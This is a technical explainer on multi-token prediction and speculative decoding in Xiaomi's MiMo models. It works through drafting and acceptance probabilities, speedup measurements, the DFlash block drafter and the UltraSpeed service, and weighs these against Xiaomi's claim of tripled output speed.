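So each V2-Flash block has 329 million parameters, and the three together have nearly a billion. Those of V2.5-Pro would have about 1.9 billion in total, or 0.2 percent of the model. The V2-Flash total is also too small to include a vocabulary matrix, which suggests that the blocks use the main model's matrix to turn their output into token scores, as DeepSeek's module does. In V2.5-Pro, that matrix has 937 million parameters, more than one block. One draft token then takes about 1.6 billion multiplications and three take 4.7 billion, compared with 42 billion for one token in the main model.

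### Why it has no experts and no global attention

A drafter has to be fast, even if that makes it less accurate. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) measured this trade-off with an 11-billion-parameter translation model from Google and separate small models as drafters. The main model accepted 82 percent of the tokens from a drafter with 800 million parameters and 75 percent from one with 77 million. But the smaller drafter made translation 3.4 times as fast, compared with 1.7 times for the larger one.

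Using experts in the MTP blocks would make them slower without adding computation. The dense network in V2.5-Pro's first layer is 16,384 numbers wide, the same as eight experts of 2,048 combined. If the MTP blocks use the same width, a token needs the same number of multiplications either way. But a layer with 384 experts has 14.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.3 billion for the dense network. When the software drafts for 64 requests at once, the tokens would use about 284 of those experts, so the chips would have to read 35 times as many weights. They would also have to exchange tokens at every drafting step.

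With global attention, the three MTP blocks in V2.5-Pro would add 16 GB to the KV cache for a context of a million tokens, on top of the 54 GB that the main model needs, and would reread those 16 GB while drafting. With sliding windows of 128 tokens, they store 2 MB. The blocks can work without global attention because the hidden state they receive has just passed through the main model's ten global layers. In NVIDIA's version of V2-Flash, all MTP layers also behave like the main model's sliding-window layers. Xiaomi later built a different drafter for V2.5-Pro, which fills a whole block of tokens in one pass and also uses sliding windows throughout, according to the description that FriendliAI republished.

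### How Xiaomi trains it

For V2-Flash, Xiaomi attached a single MTP block during pre-training to save computation. The block's error counts towards the loss that training tries to reduce:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × MTP loss

The weight λ was 0.3 for the first 22 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the last five trillion. Suppose the main model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, and the MTP block gives the correct token after it a probability of one quarter. The two losses are 0.69 and 1.39, so the total is 1.11 when λ is 0.3 and 0.83 when λ is 0.1. The MTP loss also changes the main model, because the block uses the main model's hidden state, which training changes to contain more information about later tokens. Xiaomi doesn't say why it lowered the weight, but the likely reason is to let the main model's next-token prediction dominate towards the end of training.

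In post-training, Xiaomi copied the block to make three and trained them jointly, each to predict a token a different distance ahead. The original block had already learned to combine a hidden state with a newer token, so the copies start with most of the ability they need. But prediction is harder for the second and third blocks, because the hidden state they receive comes from one or two tokens further back.

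A developer could skip this step and run the same block three times. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, explains the drawback using DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek trained a single layer to predict one extra token but uses it to predict two, so the main model rejects the second draft token more often. Like MiMo, GLM-5 uses three MTP steps in training, but they share one set of parameters, which saves memory. Its acceptance length, the average number of tokens gained per checking pass, was 2.76 on a private set of prompts, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the same number of drafting steps. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only modest evidence for training on every step.

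Xiaomi says it kept V2-Flash's three-layer MTP for V2.5-Pro, but it doesn't publish the loss weights or the point at which it copied the block.

### One cycle of drafting and checking

Suppose the model is writing "The ferry leaves the harbour at noon", and each word is one token. The main model has processed "The ferry" and chosen "leaves" as the next token. The three MTP blocks now draft in turn:

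1. The first combines the main model's hidden state for "ferry" with the embedding of "leaves" and drafts "the".
2. The second combines the same hidden state with "the" and drafts "harbour".
3. The third combines it with "harbour" and drafts "today".

The main model then processes "leaves the harbour today" in one pass, much as it processes a short input in prefill. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the prediction after each token is the same as if the model had generated the sentence one token at a time. For now, we assume that the model always picks its most likely token.

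| Token processed | Main model's next token | Draft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves | the | the | accepted |
| the | harbour | harbour | accepted |
| harbour | at | today | rejected, "at" takes its place |
| today | – | – | discarded, since "today" was wrong |

One pass has produced three tokens, two from the drafts and one from the main model. The software deletes the keys and values of "today" from the cache, and the next cycle starts from "at". If the third draft had been right too, the last row would have given a fourth token. If the first draft had been wrong, the pass would still have produced one correct token, so speculative decoding never needs more passes of the main model than ordinary decoding.

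Xiaomi uses this arrangement in the launch example on the V2.5-Pro model card, with three drafting steps and four tokens to check: the three drafts and the token already chosen. The software keeps only the top candidate at each step, so the drafts form a single chain.

### The acceptance rule

In practice, a model usually doesn't pick the most likely token every time. It draws the next token at random according to its probabilities, and for V2.5-Pro Xiaomi recommends this kind of sampling. Comparing the draft with one "right" answer then no longer works. Leviathan and colleagues solved this with a rule that uses both sets of probabilities. Let P(x) be the main model's probability for token x, and Q(x) the drafter's. The software accepts a drafted token x with probability

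min(1, P(x) / Q(x))

So it always keeps a drafted token whose probability under the main model is at least as high as under the drafter, and sometimes rejects one whose probability is lower. After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, P(x) − Q(x)), so the replacement is always a token that is more likely under the main model than under the drafter.

Take the position after "harbour", with three possible tokens:

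| Token | Main model, P | Drafter, Q | Chance of accepting it if drafted | Drafted and accepted | Added by replacement | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| today | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| early | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The drafter proposes "today" half the time, and the software rejects two fifths of those proposals, or 0.2 of all cases. In each of these cases the replacement is "at", the only token to which the drafter gives a lower probability than the main model does. The final column matches the main model's probabilities. If the software drew the replacement from P unchanged, it could choose "today" again after rejecting it, and the final probability of "today" would be 0.36 instead of 0.3.

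The same holds for any two distributions. The probability that token x is drafted and accepted is min(P(x), Q(x)), and the replacement step adds P(x) − min(P(x), Q(x)), so the total is P(x) whatever Q is. Even a drafter that chose tokens at random would leave the output distribution unchanged, but the main model would reject nearly all of its tokens.

The chance that the software accepts a draft is the sum of min(P(x), Q(x)) over all tokens, which is 0.8 in the example. If the drafter always proposes its top candidate, as in Xiaomi's launch example, one can treat Q as 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. The rule then accepts "today" with probability 0.3. The output is still exact, but the chance of acceptance falls further when the drafter's first choice differs from the main model's. The guarantee of exact output assumes exact arithmetic. On real chips, a pass with four tokens may round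 slightly differently from a pass with one, which can occasionally change which of two close candidates is chosen.

### How many tokens does a pass produce?

Suppose the main model accepts each draft with the same probability p, as long as it has accepted the drafts before it. Every pass produces one token from the main model itself. The first draft adds a token with probability p. The second adds one only if the main model accepts both, which has probability p², and the third requires all three, with probability p³. The expected acceptance length is therefore

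1 + p + p² + p³ = (1 − p⁴) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.8, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or 2.95 tokens per pass. About half of all passes produce all four tokens, and a fifth produce only one.

| Acceptance probability p | Tokens per pass with three drafts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.88 |
| 0.7 | 2.53 |
| 0.8 | 2.95 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 |
| 0.95 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 4 |

A pass can produce at most four tokens, however good the drafts are. An average of three tokens requires p to be about 0.81, and the 3.6 that Xiaomi reports as V2-Flash's best case corresponds to about 0.93. With a single draft per pass, the formula shortens to 1 + p. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that V3's main model accepts the module's first draft 80 to 90 percent of the time, so a pass with only that draft should produce 1.8 to 1.9 tokens. This is consistent with the 1.8-times speedup that DeepSeek reports.

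A constant p is a simplification, because acceptance is higher where the text is predictable, such as in boilerplate code, and the later MTP blocks are likely to do worse than the first. With three different probabilities, the expected length is 1 + p₁ + p₁p₂ + p₁p₂p₃. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the expected length is 3.12 tokens, more than if all three were 0.8. The first block matters most because its acceptance probability appears in every term after the 1.

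At p = 0.8, a fourth draft would add an average of only 0.41 tokens per pass, and the average total would never exceed five tokens, however many drafts were added. Each extra draft still requires another drafting step and one more token to check.

### Why checking costs less than writing

Checking four tokens takes about four times as much arithmetic as writing one. At p = 0.8, the main model does 4 / 2.95 = 1.36 times as many operations for each token it keeps as it would without drafting, because some of the work goes into drafts it rejects. The extra arithmetic adds little time because decoding usually leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle while data loads from memory.

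Multi-token prediction most directly makes KV cache reads more efficient. In ordinary decoding, V2.5-Pro performs about 16 operations for each byte of cache it reads. When four tokens of the same request share one read, this rises to 64, still far below the roughly 300 operations per byte that an H100 can perform. LMSYS's *SGLang Day-0 Support for MiMo-V2-Flash Model* (2025) explains that the cache eventually limits speed however many requests the software combines, and that drafting can then use the remaining computing power.

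Processing four tokens in one pass requires reading more weights than processing one, because each token goes to its own eight experts. If the router spreads the tokens evenly, four of them use about 31 experts per layer. For a single request with a short context, the chips then read about 109 GB of weights per pass instead of 49 GB. With each pass producing an average of 2.95 tokens, that is 37 GB per token, or about a quarter less than generating one token at a time. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, which would make the true figure lower.

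The overhead is smaller in a larger batch. With 64 requests, going from one token per request to four raises the share of experts in use from about three quarters to nearly all, an increase of only about a third. Computation can become the bottleneck if the batch grows much further, or if the chip has little computing power relative to its memory speed. LMSYS cites Nvidia's H20 as an example of such a chip and warns that long drafts can slow it down.

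### Faster samples for reinforcement learning

Xiaomi also wants to use the module in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes many answers to a set of tasks, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The writing stage, or rollout, usually takes the most time because the model decodes long answers token by token. For V2-Flash, Xiaomi gives two reasons why drafting should help with rollouts.

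Training tends to be more stable when the answers come from the current version of the model (on-policy training). This works best with small batches and frequent updates, but small batches leave the chips underused. Drafting gives the chips more tokens to process per request, so the developer doesn't need more requests to keep them busy. The training stays on-policy because the acceptance rule ensures that the answers still follow the current model's probabilities.

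The other reason is stragglers. Suppose 64 answers start together, 63 of them finish within 10,000 tokens, and the last one runs to 60,000. Most of the hardware then sits idle while the model writes the last 50,000 tokens for a single request. At 2.95 tokens per pass, those tokens take about 17,000 passes instead of 50,000. Each pass takes longer than an ordinary one, because a lone request gets little benefit from sharing experts. The gain is larger if the straggler has a long context, since the drafts then share one reading of a large cache. At a million tokens, V2.5-Pro would read about 55 GB of weights and cache per output token, compared with just over 100 GB without drafting.

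Reinforcement learning also keeps changing the main model, so the MTP blocks need to be updated to match it. If a block still predicted the outputs of an earlier version, its drafts would be rejected more often, but the answers would still be valid samples from the new version. Xiaomi doesn't say how often it updates the blocks during this stage, and its V2-Flash report gives speeds for decoding but not for whole training runs.

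## Does multi-token prediction triple output speed?

The three-block MTP module that Xiaomi released with V2.5-Pro probably does not triple output speed. Xiaomi says on the model card that it does, but gives no measurement. SGLang's *MiMo V2 Flash* guide had already made the same claim, in the same words, for the earlier V2-Flash. Xiaomi's published measurements for V2-Flash show speedups of 1.82 to 2.70 times. Xiaomi has since replaced the V2.5-Pro module with a drafter that predicts seven tokens at once and can achieve larger speedups on predictable text.

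### From 3.6 tokens per pass to 2.4 times the speed

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* compares decoding with and without the three MTP blocks, using inputs of 16K tokens and outputs of 1K. The batch size is the number of requests per server node. The last column, calculated from Xiaomi's figures, is the acceptance length divided by the speedup.

| Batch size | Speedup at acceptance length 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | Cycle cost |
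|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.86 | 1.99 | 2.12 | 2.25 | 2.39 | 2.52 | 1.51 |
| 48 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.21 | 2.34 | 2.47 | 1.54 |
| 64 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 2.25 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.67 | 1.42 |
| 96 | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.28 | 2.42 | 2.56 | 2.70 | 1.41 |
| 128 | 1.82 | 1.94 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.33 | 2.46 | 1.54 |

An acceptance length of 3.6 makes V2-Flash about 2.4 times as fast, averaged over the five batch sizes. It would be 3.6 times as fast only if a cycle of drafting and checking took no longer than an ordinary decoding step. In fact, a cycle takes 1.41 to 1.54 times as long:

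speedup = acceptance length / cycle cost

The cycle cost is the same across each row because the main model processes all four tokens before the software knows how many it will keep. (The rows are so regular that Xiaomi may have timed one cycle per batch size and calculated the rest.)

To triple the speed at the best of these batch sizes, a pass would have to produce 3 × 1.41 = 4.2 tokens. With three drafts it can produce at most four, so even perfect drafts would give a speedup of 2.8. With an acceptance length of 3.6, tripling the speed would require a cycle to take no longer than 1.2 ordinary steps.

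The extra time comes partly from running the three blocks one after another and partly from checking four tokens per request instead of one. If a node runs the whole model and the router spreads tokens evenly, 32 requests use 64 percent of the experts in a layer without drafting and 98 percent with it, so the chips must read many more weights. With 128 requests, ordinary decoding already uses 98 percent, but the extra time is still as great as at any other batch size, so something else must slow the cycle down. Xiaomi attributes the variation to computation, memory traffic and the efficiency of the GPU programs.

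V2.5-Pro might speed up slightly more than V2-Flash. Its three drafts take about 11 percent as many multiplications as one token in the main model, compared with about 19 percent in V2-Flash if the two models have the same vocabulary. But Xiaomi hasn't published how long each cycle of drafting and checking takes in V2.5-Pro.

"Triple" could also be true of a different measure, the total output of each chip when every user receives text at the same speed. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Speculative Decoding* makes this comparison for another large mixture-of-experts model. At 73 tokens per second per user, an Nvidia B200 produced 2,984 tokens per second with multi-token prediction, 3.4 times the 890 it produced without it. Without multi-token prediction, a server has to keep its batches small to reach that speed, which leaves much of the chip unused. On the older H200, SemiAnalysis found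 a gain of only 1.9 times by the same kind of comparison. Xiaomi's phrase "output speed" more naturally means how fast the text arrives, which is what its V2-Flash table measures.

### Why predictable text gains more

The software accepts more drafts when the main model gives one next token a high probability. Suppose the main model samples randomly and its most likely token has a probability of 0.95, as a closing tag on a web page might. If the drafter proposes that token, the software accepts it 95 percent of the time. If the most likely token has a probability of only 0.5, the software rejects it half the time, even though the drafter could not have proposed a better one.

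Xiaomi tested this on V2-Flash by comparing acceptance length with next-token cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. Low values mean predictable text. Xiaomi fitted this curve to the results from several benchmarks:

y = 4(1 − 0.58x^0.58)

Here x is the cross-entropy and y is the acceptance length. The curve reaches its maximum of four tokens at x = 0. The table shows calculations for two other points, assuming natural logarithms and the cycle times above.

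| | Predictable text | Less predictable text |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy x | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Typical probability of the next token | 95% | 74% |
| x^0.58 | 0.176 | 0.497 |
| Acceptance length y | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Speedup | 2.3 to 2.5 | 1.8 to 2.0 |

Acceptance length falls fastest when uncertainty is low. An increase in uncertainty from 0 to 0.05 reduces the acceptance length by 0.41 tokens, while an increase from 0.25 to 0.30 reduces it by only 0.12. The acceptance length was about 3.6 on WebDev, a test of writing web pages, and much lower on MMLU-Pro's exam questions.

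The curve accounts for 99.5 percent of the variation Xiaomi saw between benchmarks, so predictability explains nearly all of it. But the curve describes only one model with one drafter, and it can't hold for very unpredictable text. Above a cross-entropy of about 1.6, it gives less than one token per pass, which is impossible because the main model always adds one itself.

### The first 128 tokens

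In Xiaomi's own service, the MTP module drafted badly at the start of every answer. Each MTP block keeps its own keys and values for a window of the last 128 tokens. According to *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series*, the servers didn't run the module during prefill, so the windows held no valid entries when the model began to write. Each output token added one entry, so a window was full only after 128 tokens. Agents mostly write short outputs, and a 60-token tool call would have ended before the module worked properly.

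Xiaomi now also runs the module during prefill. It adapted the prefix cache in CPU memory and external storage too, because a reused prefix could otherwise have left the same gap. Xiaomi reports a speedup of 2.3 times for tokens 0 to 128 and 1.5 times for tokens 128 to 256, but does not give the baseline.

If the comparison is with ordinary decoding, 2.3 is in line with the V2-Flash results, but it would be strange for the module to do worse as the answer gets longer. If the comparison is with the faulty service, the big gain at the start makes sense, but there should be little left to gain after token 128. Perhaps the two figures are for whole answers of those lengths. An answer of 256 tokens whose first half became 2.3 times as fast would be about 1.4 times as fast overall, fairly close to 1.5. In that case, the figures measure the effect of the repair and can't be used to test the claim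 of tripled speed.

### Independent speed tests

Outside tests of V2.5-Pro measure its output speed but don't show how much multi-token prediction increases it. On Xiaomi's API, Artificial Analysis measured 67 tokens per second with step-by-step reasoning turned on and 61 with it off. The smaller V2.5 reached 85. With reasoning off, Artificial Analysis measured V2.5-Pro at 52.5 tokens per second on Zyphra and 47.3 on DeepInfra. None of these tests includes a run without drafting, and the speeds also depend on each host's chips and batch sizes.

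LMSYS reported that V2-Flash generated about 150 tokens per second per request on H200 chips, with inputs of up to 64K tokens and 16 requests per group of chips. It attributes this speed to the sliding windows and the MTP module together. The benchmark used an acceptance length of 3.6, which is Xiaomi's best case, and did not include a run without the module.

This gap has become harder to fill for V2.5-Pro. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists only one remaining host, GMI, and shows no speed for it. Anyone with enough chips could still run the downloaded weights with and without the module.

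### Filling a block in one pass

The MTP module can't easily gain much by drafting more tokens, because each draft has to wait for the one before. Chen, Liang and Liu (2026), in *DFlash*, introduce a drafter that avoids this wait. They describe the cost of speculative decoding as

time per token = (drafting time + checking time) / acceptance length

A sequential drafter's total drafting time grows with each token it drafts. DFlash starts from the last token the main model has confirmed, called the anchor, and adds empty positions after it, called masks. The drafter fills all the masks in a single pass, and the main model then checks the guesses as usual. For "The ferry leaves the harbour at noon", with "leaves" as the anchor, the drafter would guess "the", "harbour", "at" and "noon" at the same time.

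The idea comes from diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions instead of going from left to right. These models usually produce worse text than ordinary ones, or need so many rounds of filling in that they lose their speed advantage. Neither problem matters much for a drafter, because the main model corrects the drafter's mistakes.

DFlash also uses the main model's hidden states more extensively. It takes them from several layers, merges them with a learned matrix and inserts the result as extra keys and values in every layer of the drafter, while MTP blocks receive the hidden state only at their input. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches using five-layer drafters for Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. The extra keys and values raised the acceptance length from 3.5 to 4.2 on the school maths test GSM8K.

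Filling the masks together makes the drafts less accurate. A sequential version of the same drafter reached an acceptance length of 4.8, because it could use each draft to choose the next. But it made the main model only 2.4 times as fast, compared with 3.3 times for the one-pass version.

Since one wrong draft makes all the later ones useless, training puts more weight on the early positions. The weight for position k is

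wₖ = exp(−(k − 1) / c)

where c sets how quickly the weight falls. The main model stays unchanged, so only the drafter has to learn.

With blocks of 16 tokens, DFlash made two small Qwen3 models 4.9 times as fast on average when they always picked the most likely token, and 4.1 times as fast when they sampled. The gain shrinks when a server is busy. On maths problems, Qwen3-8B was 5.1 times as fast with one request and 2.8 times as fast with 32 simultaneous requests, at an average acceptance length of 8.0. Dividing the acceptance length by the speedup, as for V2-Flash, shows that each cycle took about 1.6 times as long as an ordinary decoding step with one request and 2.9 times as long with 32.

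Mixture-of-experts models such as V2.5-Pro gain less speed from long blocks when they handle few requests at once. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B had an acceptance length of 8.1 on the programming test HumanEval but ran only 3.5 times as fast with one request, probably because checking 16 tokens uses many more experts than writing one.

Once drafting takes a single pass, most of the time goes into checking. *DScale* (2026) profiled DFlash on Qwen3-8B with 16 requests at once and found that checking took 83 percent of the GPU's working time and drafting 11 percent. A shorter block reduces the work of checking but limits how many tokens a pass can produce. When Chen and colleagues cut the block from 16 tokens to 8, without retraining the drafter, the acceptance length on maths problems fell from 6.3 to 5.1.

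### Xiaomi's drafter for V2.5-Pro

In June 2026, Xiaomi used a DFlash drafter in MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed, a faster version of its API service offered for a two-week trial. Xiaomi limited the block to eight tokens, the anchor and seven drafts, so that checking would take little compute and the service could handle more requests at once.

Xiaomi's model card lists five drafter layers, each with a sliding window of 1,024 tokens. For one request, their keys and values take up about 21 MB in 16-bit numbers, however long the context is. With global attention, they would take up 21 GB at a million tokens. The drafter gets its hidden states from layers 1, 16, 32, 48 and 70 of the main model (counting from 1), which are all global layers. Xiaomi doesn't comment on this choice, but it gives the drafter information from layers that have just attended to the whole context.

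Xiaomi's announcement gives acceptance lengths of 6.30 for coding, 5.56 for mathematics and 4.29 for agents. The model card lists the benchmarks and adds two lower results. In the table, the acceptance probability is the constant probability per draft that would produce each result, and the last column shows the acceptance length that three drafts would give at that probability.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Acceptance length | Acceptance probability | With three drafts |
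|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDev | writing web pages | 6.30 | 0.93 | 3.6 |
| Math500 | competition maths | 5.56 | 0.89 | 3.4 |
| HumanEval | short Python programs | 4.54 | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| SWE-Bench | repairing real software | 4.29 | 0.81 | 3.0 |
| MT-Bench | general conversation | 3.18 | 0.70 | 2.6 |

Xiaomi's figure for "coding" is therefore the result for web pages, the most predictable of the three kinds of programming it tested. V2-Flash's MTP module had an acceptance length of about 3.6 on WebDev, so the chance of accepting a draft was about the same, at 0.93. If the two tests are comparable, the new drafter produces more tokens per pass because it drafts seven tokens instead of three, not because it is more accurate per token.

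Xiaomi says 6.30 means the main model accepts six to seven of eight draft tokens. But if Xiaomi counts the way Chen and colleagues do, one of the 6.30 tokens comes from the main model, which leaves 5.3 accepted draft tokens out of seven.

These results may not hold for long contexts. Chen and colleagues tested a drafter trained on texts of up to 4K tokens and found that its acceptance length on one set of questions fell from 4.9 at 1K tokens to 3.6 at 16K. After a little training on longer texts, it reached 6.1 at 16K. Xiaomi trained its drafter on positions throughout long sequences, which should help, but it doesn't report results by context length.

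The best outside evidence is a user's test of the smaller V2.5 with its own DFlash drafter. *MiMo-V2.5 + DFlash speculative decoding on a 2× DGX Spark pair*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports speeds for one request at a time on two small desktop machines. At temperature 0, the model always picks its most likely token, and a temperature of 0.7 adds some randomness.

| Type of output | Temperature | Tokens per second | Speedup |
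|---|---|---|---|
| No drafting | – | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Prose | 0 | 27.6 | 1.2 |
| Prose | 0.7 | 24.4 | 1.1 |
| Code | 0 | 45.4 | 2.0 |
| Code | 0.7 | 44.1 | 2.0 |
| Maths, step by step | 0 | 55.1 | 2.5 |
| JSON (structured data) | 0 | 66.9 | 3.0 |

Only JSON, a rigid data format with many repeated names and brackets, came out three times as fast. Prose sped up very little, especially with random sampling. The post also mentions a bug report in which the V2.5-Pro drafter produced 1.42 tokens per pass instead of the advertised 6.30. On the smaller model, the post reports an initial measurement of 1.85, before the results above. Outsiders have therefore not confirmed Xiaomi's acceptance lengths for V2.5-Pro.

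### How UltraSpeed reached 1,000 tokens per second

Xiaomi reports that UltraSpeed generated more than 1,000 tokens per second on one server with eight GPUs, but doesn't say which GPUs it used. UltraSpeed combined three changes: the DFlash drafter, experts stored in 4 bits, and software from TileRT, a company that specialises in fast inference. Xiaomi charged three times the normal price for about ten times the speed. Nobody has published a test with only one of the three changes, so how much each contributed to the speedup has to be estimated.

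Tokens per second equal tokens per pass multiplied by passes per second. Suppose the ordinary service produces three tokens per pass. At the 67 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured, it makes about 22 passes per second. To reach 1,000 tokens per second at 6.30 tokens per pass, UltraSpeed needs about 159 passes per second. It would then produce about twice as many tokens per pass as the ordinary service and make about seven times as many passes per second. The drafter accounts for the increase in tokens per pass, while the increase in passes per second comes from some mixture of TileRT's software, the 4-bit experts, drafting that takes less compute, and smaller batches.

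The same 159 passes per second would give about 680 tokens per second for software repair and 510 for conversation. Both figures fall within the range of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens per second that the cloud company Vercel lists for UltraSpeed.

The estimates below count the weights that the chips read for each output token, to show what the 4-bit experts contribute. They are for a single request with a short context and assume that the router spreads tokens evenly. They use the acceptance lengths from the V2.5-Pro table above and leave out the drafter's own weights.

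| | 8-bit experts, GB per output token | 4-bit experts, GB per output token |
|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 49 | 40 |
| Web pages, three drafts | 30 | 20 |
| Web pages, seven drafts | 29 | 18 |
| Software repair, three drafts | 36 | 24 |
| Software repair, seven drafts | 43 | 26 |

The 4-bit format saves more when the model checks more tokens at once. Going from three drafts to seven saves almost nothing for web pages and makes software repair worse, though shared experts may lower the true figures for long blocks. Even so, the longer block probably helps mainly by requiring fewer passes, each of which has a fixed overhead. With a long context, the longer block also spreads each read of the KV cache over more tokens.

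TileRT reduces this fixed overhead. An ordinary inference program launches thousands of small GPU programs, called kernels, one after another, and the chip sits idle briefly between them. At 159 cycles per second, all 70 layers of the main model and the drafter's five must run in 6.3 milliseconds, so these pauses matter. TileRT compiles the whole decoding process into one program that stays on the GPU. One part of the chip can fetch the weights for the next step while another computes.

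Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, tested the TileRT software on the model GLM-5. With 8K tokens of input and FP8 weights, eight B200 chips produced 340 tokens per second for one user, three times the best conventional FP8 result of 114. With 1K of input, TileRT reached 494 tokens per second, 3.6 times the conventional speed. The conventional results came from different chips, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

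If TileRT gained as much on V2.5-Pro, it would account for the larger factor in the sevenfold rise in passes per second, and the other changes would account for a factor of about two. TileRT's own account, *TileRT's Two Leaps to 1000 Tokens/s on a 1T-Parameter Model*, is similar. It says the new way of running programs raised the speed from dozens of tokens per second to hundreds, and joint work on the model and the software raised it past 1,000.

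This speed leaves less capacity for other users. Shan and colleagues report that the version of TileRT they tested handles only one request at a time on each decoding server. In their GLM-5 test with 8K of input, it processed 160 tokens per second per chip, counting input and output, while a conventional system processed about 240 and still gave each user 154 tokens per second. They confirm that Xiaomi used TileRT in production for UltraSpeed, but TileRT's MiMo version is not public. Outsiders can run Xiaomi's published weights and drafter in SGLang, but that wouldn't reproduce the full setup.

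### The drafter in V2.6

Xiaomi made this kind of drafter standard in V2.6. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, both the Pro and the Flash model have a five-layer drafter that predicts seven tokens in one pass. The tokens in a block can attend to each other in both directions and to at most 1,024 positions before the anchor. Xiaomi still pre-trains the main model with a sliding-window MTP module, but now does so to improve the model itself and uses the new drafter to speed up output.
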